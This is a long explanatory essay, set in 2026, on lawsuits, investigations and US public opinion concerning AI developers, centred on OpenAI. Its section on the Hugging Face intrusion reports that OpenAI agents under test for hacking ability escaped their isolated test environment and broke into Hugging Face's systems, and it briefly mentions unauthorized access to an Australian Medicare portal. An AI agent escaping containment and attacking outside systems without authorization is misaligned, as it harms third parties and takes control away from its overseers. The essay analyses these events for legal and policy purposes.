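In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and shot six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors read the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the company. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and that hundreds of millions of people use it for legitimate purposes.

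In Florida, a person who helps with someone else's crime is guilty of it only if they meant the crime to happen. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent, which would be difficult because chatbots answer most questions without any employee reading them. Uthmeier may have recognized this problem when, in September, he called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, as reported in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. At the end of that month, FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* still described his inquiry as a probe into possible charges.

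A civil suit does not require proof of criminal intent. On 1 June Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists the claims, which include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Uthmeier mainly alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon ruled that it clearly did not qualify and sent it back.

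### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report based partly on unnamed sources, gives this sequence.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 | An agent tried to leave its isolated test environment at OpenAI |
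| 11 to 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face took place |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it |
| 18 to 19 | OpenAI's staff found signs of the escape in their own logs |
| About 20 | The two companies spoke about the hack for the first time |
| 21 | OpenAI told the public that its agent was responsible |

Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI made contact. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the report but did not identify them. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) quotes a 26 August post in which OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". By saying this, OpenAI conceded that it had lost control of its agents, but also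 denied the intent that a criminal charge would need.

State officials had acted before that post appeared. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general warned Altman to preserve records of the incident (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). A company that destroys evidence after such a warning can face penalties even if it would have won the underlying case. According to Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026), a coalition that included Alabama sent a letter demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the hack until it could show that the tests were under control. Such a letter has no legal force of its own. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing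 the breach with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report.

California went further that autumn and subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but is not a finding that it broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta, who said developers have a legal duty to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development" or after release. Bonta was thus claiming authority over research inside a company's own laboratory, which matters because one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was not yet on sale.

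On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can sue companies that mislead the public and act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

Australia opened an inquiry after unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Florida also cites that intrusion in its case. OpenAI published six reports on misbehaving agents in September, but according to Tom's Hardware, none covered the Australian incident.

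### Why an escaped agent is hard to prosecute

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and takes information from it. It also punishes people who deliberately damage a computer, but those who cause damage recklessly or by accident are guilty only if they broke in on purpose.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to disable any, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had designed the program to enter other people's machines and the law did not require him to intend the damage. OpenAI's staff were testing their agents' hacking skills, but nobody has shown that they wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. If they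 did not, a prosecutor could not show the intent to gain access that was enough to convict Morris.

The prosecutor might look for that intent in the agent. American law does not treat software as a person who can commit a crime, so the agent's aims would count only if the law attributed them to OpenAI. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, a company has been liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, and the rule assumes a human with a guilty mind.

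Legal scholars disagree about whether to extend the rule. In "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020), Mihailis Diamantis argued that the law must sometimes treat a company as intending what its automated systems decide, because otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms. Courts would then have to work out what a program intended, and a model's account of its reasons may not match the process that produced its behaviour. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoided that problem in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024). They would judge AI by objective standards such as reasonable care, and would not let a company lower its duty of care by using software in place of a person. Their approach works well for negligence suits but does not help a prosecutor who must prove intent.

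In "Punishing Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered whether the law should punish AI systems themselves. They thought the idea was coherent but preferred to expand civil liability and make modest changes to criminal law, because these could achieve most of what convicting an AI would.

A harder argument concerns what a developer knows about its tests as a group. Suppose each test carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent gets out and attacks somebody, and the company runs 3,000 independent tests. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95 per cent. The company can be nearly certain that an attack will happen without knowing which test will cause it or who the victim will be. Kenneth Simons argued in "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012) that this kind of knowledge is usually much less blameworthy than knowing that a particular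 act will hurt a particular person. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can expect some workers to die, but courts do not treat it as a murderer. Even if a court accepted that OpenAI had this statistical knowledge, the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead of knowledge. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. According to The Straits Times, people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company often ran several tests at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Falling behind looks like carelessness. It might be wilful blindness if managers had suspected that agents were attacking outsiders and had chosen not to read the logs, but no published evidence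 shows that they did.

Carelessness is usually not a crime, though legislators can make it one. Under the Clean Water Act, for instance, a person can go to prison for negligently polluting a river. In 1999 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a construction supervisor in Alaska who was at home when a worker ruptured an oil pipeline with a digging machine. Congress has passed no similar law for AI. Hugging Face could sue for its losses under the hacking law, but it too would have to prove an intentional break-in, and the law bars suits over negligent software design.

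Australian prosecutors might find it slightly easier to make a case against a company. Australia's hacking offence also requires intent and knowledge, but its criminal code allows a court to find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. Prosecutors would still have to link the access to something an employee or other representative of the company did.

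### Laws that do not depend on intent

State attorneys general have turned to civil laws under which a company's carelessness, or the effect of its statements on customers, can be enough.

| Legal basis | What the state or plaintiff must broadly show | Difficulty in the AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The business misled consumers or treated them unfairly | A break-in during an internal test is far removed from anything a customer bought |
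| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | Courts have no settled standard of care for testing AI agents |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with public health or safety | Courts disagree about whether this covers lawful products |

Consumer protection law is the easiest legal basis for a case when the complaint concerns the chatbot itself. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Report, calls the suits the most significant coordinated action by states against an AI company. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) says the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it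 in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. If OpenAI told parents that the product was safe for children and it was not, a state does not have to show that anyone at the company meant to harm a child.

Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the attorneys general came from both major parties. Kris Kobach of Kansas said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath." According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect but that the company had added protections for younger users and would keep improving them. The states also cite the hacking incidents as evidence of how OpenAI manages risk. Consumer law applies less directly to those incidents, because the experiment that reached Hugging Face was not part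 of what a parent buys when paying for ChatGPT. A state could try to connect the two by arguing that OpenAI's promises of safety covered the whole company.

Public nuisance law once dealt mostly with blocked roads and foul smells. States have since used it against makers of harmful products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. A suit over AI therefore has a better chance in California, and what the executives knew will be an important issue there.

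On 12 November, four non-profits (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and that the other companies did not immediately respond. The groups are suing under section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. The section in effect lets them base their case on other rules, and they cite state policies on the safe development of frontier AI, public nuisance and unauthorized access to computers.

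They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and a developer can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. The non-profits must also show that they lost money or property, as section 17200 requires of private parties who sue. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff and money to counter the practice it is suing over, but the judge may ask whether these groups did more than their usual campaigning.

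### Orders to stop building

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends. It would require OpenAI to stop developing new models unless independent outsiders approved them and set safeguards. OpenAI would also have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, calling the product safe, and using tricks that prolong conversations. OpenAI answered that it had announced a pause in training its most capable models three days earlier and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Pusateri said the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". As of mid-November, the judge had not ruled on the motion.

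Someone seeking an injunction before trial normally has to show that they will probably win, that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair, and that the order would serve the public. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing a law that expressly provides for injunctions needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning. Under that standard, the court could grant the order without deciding whether a catastrophe is likely.

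Uthmeier would still have to connect the remedy to the offence. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to correct its advertising or keep children off the service. A ban on developing new models would not help a parent who relied on a false statement about the existing one. Negligence and nuisance claims fit such a ban better because both concern dangerous conduct, but they would require much more evidence about what the next model might do. He also demands that ChatGPT stop using first-person language, which would raise the free speech questions that courts considered in the encryption cases.

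The order might also apply only in Florida. Tom's Hardware notes that the provision Uthmeier relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and doubts that it could reach further. A court can sometimes order a company to act elsewhere, but OpenAI is based in California, and Florida's power over it depends largely on what it does in Florida. The US Supreme Court has also said that a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful in the state where it took place. A judge in Highlands County would have a much stronger legal basis for stopping OpenAI from offering unapproved models to Floridians than for stopping a training run in Texas. An order limited to Florida could still affect OpenAI's decisions elsewhere, because about 7 per cent of Americans live there and the company might prefer getting outside approval to losing them as customers.

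The eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Courts generally require an injunction to be specific enough for the defendant to know what it forbids. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment with human values, so eight judges could disagree about what OpenAI had to prove.

The non-profits ask for a simpler rule that would bar each defendant from developing or deploying a system more capable than its current best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so geography is less of an obstacle. The judge would face a problem like the one in the 1979 *Progressive* case, in which Judge Warren weighed a small chance of thermonuclear war against a temporary loss of press freedom. A halt to training would suppress less speech than Warren's order did,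 but it would cost the companies a great deal, and developers it did not cover could continue training.

### When warnings become evidence

By September 2026 some of the strongest statements about the danger were coming from the AI industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, publicly agreed with him. Employees of AI developers also issued a warning in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown and said that if experiments were unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

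Uthmeier based much of his motion on such statements. He quoted Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who had written that "broader interventions are required". He also cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that humans would keep control of them. Uthmeier wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", and invited Altman to join his request.

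The non-profits did the same with all five developers. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cited Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes. They also used a document that Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November, two days before they sued. According to Athrappully, Anthropic warned in the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

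Courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own statements against it. In these cases the statements help to show that executives knew of a danger, which matters for negligence, failure to warn and, in California, nuisance. They prove less about the danger itself. Amodei's 25 per cent is an opinion about future systems, so it does not show whether a particular test in July was careless or whether ChatGPT harmed a particular child.

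Some of the warnings may even help OpenAI. Florida accuses the company of hiding its product's dangers, but the state's motion cites many dangers that people at the company announced in public. OpenAI could argue that describing a risk to the Security Council is the opposite of concealing it. Florida's best answer is that a parent who hears about threats to civilization still doesn't know that a chatbot might encourage a depressed teenager to self-harm. That answer is convincing for the claims about children but much less so for the demand to stop new models, which rests on the risks executives had discussed most openly.

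Uthmeier also overstated the defendants' position when he wrote that they had "publicly endorsed" the order he wanted. Altman and Amodei supported limits on the whole industry, and a company that wants everyone to slow down may reasonably refuse to do so alone. The companies can't just agree to slow down together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. An order in the San Francisco case would bind five large developers at once without an agreement between them.

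If warnings can become evidence, lawyers may advise executives and researchers to stop giving them. The risk is probably greatest for detailed incident reports. An engineer who writes "we should have caught this" in an internal review gives colleagues useful information, but a plaintiff could later show that sentence to a jury. Engadget notes that Uthmeier used OpenAI's recent security disclosures to justify his motion. Tom's Hardware describes OpenAI's six published reports as a small portion of the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating, so the companies have wide discretion over what to publish.

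So far the companies have kept speaking publicly about risks. OpenAI called the July intrusion a warning shot two days after Alabama opened its investigation, and Anthropic filed its warning about insurance six weeks after Florida's motion. These examples are weak evidence, since outsiders cannot see any statements that lawyers prevented. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks. A business that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its main risks and can face large claims if it leaves them out. California's SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Hiding risks can also be expensive, as tobacco companies found when courts saw what their scientists had known about smoking.

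American law already protects candour in other settings. Plaintiffs usually can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it, because legislators and judges did not want to discourage improvements. That rule could help OpenAI keep its pause in training from being used against it, but it does not cover warnings. Federal law goes further in aviation and keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports out of suits for damages. Legislators could protect AI incident reports in a similar way while leaving the underlying logs and emails available to courts. Developers would have less reason to hide an incident, and victims could still prove what happened.

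### The Justice Department's task force

The federal government was slower to organize its enforcement than the states. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department, which he announced on 5 November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The memorandum, which National Law Review (2026) quotes at length, gives the group six functions:

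1. Organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.
2. Keep investigations by different offices from getting in one another's way.
3. Recommend which kinds of misuse to pursue first.
4. Act as the main contact for other agencies and for the Super Intelligence Force, the government-wide group that Trump had created in the autumn.
5. Take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the civil suits that the department brings.
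6. Write guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI and on judging companies' safeguards, and advise on laws that would support innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, created the earlier task force in January under Trump's order against state AI laws, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Her memorandum setting it up, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quoted Trump's view that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The new group has therefore inherited the job of protecting developers from state rules as well as enforcing federal law against those who misuse AI. The states' suits against OpenAI are harder to attack as regulation, because most of them use consumer laws that apply to every business. A state court order that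 halted model development would be a much easier target.

Under the notice rule, federal prosecutors should tell the task force, when it asks, that they want to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges or settle. The rule does not expressly require the task force's approval. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that prosecutors can skip the notice in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to the public or a risk of losing evidence, and that the process is not meant to delay cases. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect delays and point out that the process gives companies' lawyers another office to approach. Central review can also restrain weak cases. After the failed prosecutions of professors under the China Initiative, Matthew Olsen required his division in Washington to supervise academic cases, which is a stronger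 check than notice.

Blanche's main concern is foreign adversaries. His memorandum's list of dangers begins with misuse of AI by "foreign state and state-sponsored actors", then by transnational criminal organizations, and then by people and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The last group could include a developer, but its description does not address a company that loses control of its own agents.

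The department addressed that situation on 3 December in nine pages of guidance for prosecutors. The Department of Justice (2026) announcement promised to investigate and prosecute misconduct involving AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department said it would not act as a "general regulator" and that the guidance creates no new legal duties. Under the guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors are to look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. They will ask what a company authorized its AI to do, how it tracked the risks and how its managers learned of incidents. A company can get credit for a serious safety programme that failed, especially if it detected the problem in time and reported it. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a programme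 works.

Under these standards, the week OpenAI took to recognize an attack by its own agents would count against its monitoring. But the delay would not prove the intent required for a hacking charge, so the developers still face their greatest legal risk in state courts.

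## 2022 to 2026: what the public thinks

Voters elect most state attorneys general, including those of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, so public opinion can influence who investigates AI developers. Pollsters have asked about four beliefs: that AI is dangerous, that it matters to national security, that government should regulate it, and that someone should stop or punish the companies building it. By late 2026 most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, thought foreign governments would use it in attacks, and wanted binding safety rules. Far fewer wanted development to stop, and there is little good polling on whether to punish the companies.

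### How worry grew

General worry about AI in the United States rose mainly in 2023. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organization, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that 38 per cent were more concerned than excited in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure was 52 per cent by August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, including in the latest survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

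Fear of extinction followed a different trend. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports one from summer 2025.

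| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The fall in 2024 and the recovery in 2025 are both probably too large to be due to chance. Since then, opinion has divided by ideology. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives.

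Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes (Gallup, 2026). The share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent.

### Before and after July 2026

Polls suggest that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not change many minds about AI. Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, asked before and after the break-in whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, the figure was 53 per cent.

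Other polls fit this pattern, though less neatly. In February, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May, and a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found 64 per cent in late September (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The three questions differed slightly, and Pew let people answer "not sure", so small differences between the results mean little. But a large change in opinion over the summer would probably have been visible.

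Some evidence points to growing concern. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was affecting society for the worse, compared with 36 per cent a month earlier. No poll in the series, which began in March, had recorded a higher figure. The September sample was 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could easily be chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in mid-September 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. By then Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown and one of the company's researchers had resigned in protest, so a rise in concern that month would not show that the hacking caused it.

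The gap between the parties may have changed more than the national average. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The change of pollster could explain part of the wider gap. But President Trump spent September rejecting calls to regulate AI, and his supporters may have followed him.

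### Wanting a slowdown and a lead over China

Americans mostly see AI as a security danger. In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after his national commission on AI closed. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within twenty years. Only 37 per cent thought AI would improve national security.

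The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which can be compared on regulation and pace with the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls.

| Opinion | Share of Americans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control is a very or extremely important task for government | About 80% | Los Angeles Times |
| Competing with China in AI is that important | Just under half | Los Angeles Times |
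| Developers should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% | The Straits Times |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China does. These two goals are compatible if China also slows down, or if the American lead is large enough to give up some of it. Otherwise, a slowdown by American companies alone would put them in conflict.

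Most people choose safety over speed when pollsters ask them to pick one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the world. In a Fox News poll of voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten favoured speed. Neither question specified how far the country might fall behind, so the answers show that people prefer caution but not how much of a lead they would give up for it.

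Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause. When a Politico poll in September 2026 asked whether to pause or continue, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue (Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026)). When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, 47 per cent chose that and 30 per cent chose a stop. Many people who would accept a pause apparently prefer a slowdown if that is an option.

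People also want rules but don't have much confidence in anyone who might write them. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither party. Voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should be in charge.

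### Jobs, electricity bills and the November elections

In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Sixty-five per cent saw a high risk to many jobs, 54 per cent a high risk of greater inequality and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction. Although 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, half said it was good for them personally.

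Worry about jobs has grown in polls that repeat the same questions. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete fell from 24 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2025, then rose to 30 per cent in March 2026. Pew found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. The main recorded worry for children is school, and in Quinnipiac's March poll a growing majority feared that AI would hurt education.

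Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six per cent said they would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. It reported that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

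The exit polls don't show that fear of rogue AI decided the election. People may also oppose data centres because they are noisy and use a great deal of water and power. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65 per cent opposed having one nearby, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) gives electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent) as leading reasons. Academics who surveyed 1,000 adults in August also found 65 per cent opposed, but electricity prices looked much less important when people explained their views in their own words, without prompting. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the academics report that 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI or its makers and 10 per cent utility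 bills.

The same academics found that opponents of data centres planned to vote for Democrats for the House by 48 per cent to 25, and that some of the link remained after accounting for party and ideology. This could mean that data centres are winning votes for Democrats, or that people who already disliked Trump's policies turned against the data centres he promoted. The clearest evidence of what voters think about data centres themselves is that they approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit them or related construction.

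Concern about extinction had little electoral weight in a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June and described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

The election may still affect how developers are policed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained the attorney general's office in five states, including Iowa and Kansas, which had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier. On election night, someone on X suggested televised trials of technology executives. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts replied that Democrats would need "new forests" to print all their subpoenas.

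### Britain, the European Union and China

Surveys from abroad allow rougher comparisons, and those cited here all predate July 2026. In autumn 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18 per cent of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50 per cent thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs. These results had hardly changed since an earlier poll. However, two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found growing support for rules. In 2022 to 2023, 62 per cent of people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and two years later 72 per cent said so.

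The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys suggest that most people in the European Union like AI but want it supervised. In 2017, 61 per cent viewed robots and AI positively and 88 per cent said these technologies needed careful management. The figures in 2024 were 62 and 84 per cent, though the later survey focused on the workplace. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about AI. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were, and the median across the countries was 34 per cent.

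Chinese respondents are much more positive. The polling company Ipsos found that 78 per cent of them thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks in 2022, and 83 per cent in 2024. The American figures were 35 and 39 per cent. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population. The question was about products, so the answers don't show what Chinese people think about catastrophic risks or policing laboratories.

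### Security professionals and AI researchers

People who work in national security share many of the public's worries about AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. Seventy-two per cent put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents.

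The practitioners also took loss of control seriously before the summer's incidents became news. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 per cent.

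Far fewer expected a catastrophe. About one in four put the chance of a global disaster caused by AI by 2050 at 10 per cent or more. Many respondents evidently think AI could escape control without causing a catastrophe. Yet among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they would accept, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level. This group can include people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, such as someone who estimates the risk at 2 per cent but would accept only 1 per cent. The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey, whose 111 respondents are not a random sample of the profession.

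AI specialists are more hopeful than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 American experts, whom it found largely through conference programmes, and 5,410 other adults. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Similar shares of both groups, 56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of other adults, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

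People can be optimistic about AI overall and still have some fear of disaster. In the 2023 survey of conference authors that MIRI's team cites, most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, but the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to extinction or something similarly bad.

### How questions and framing change the answer

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction vary enormously with the question.

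| What respondents said | Share | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They were very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% | September |
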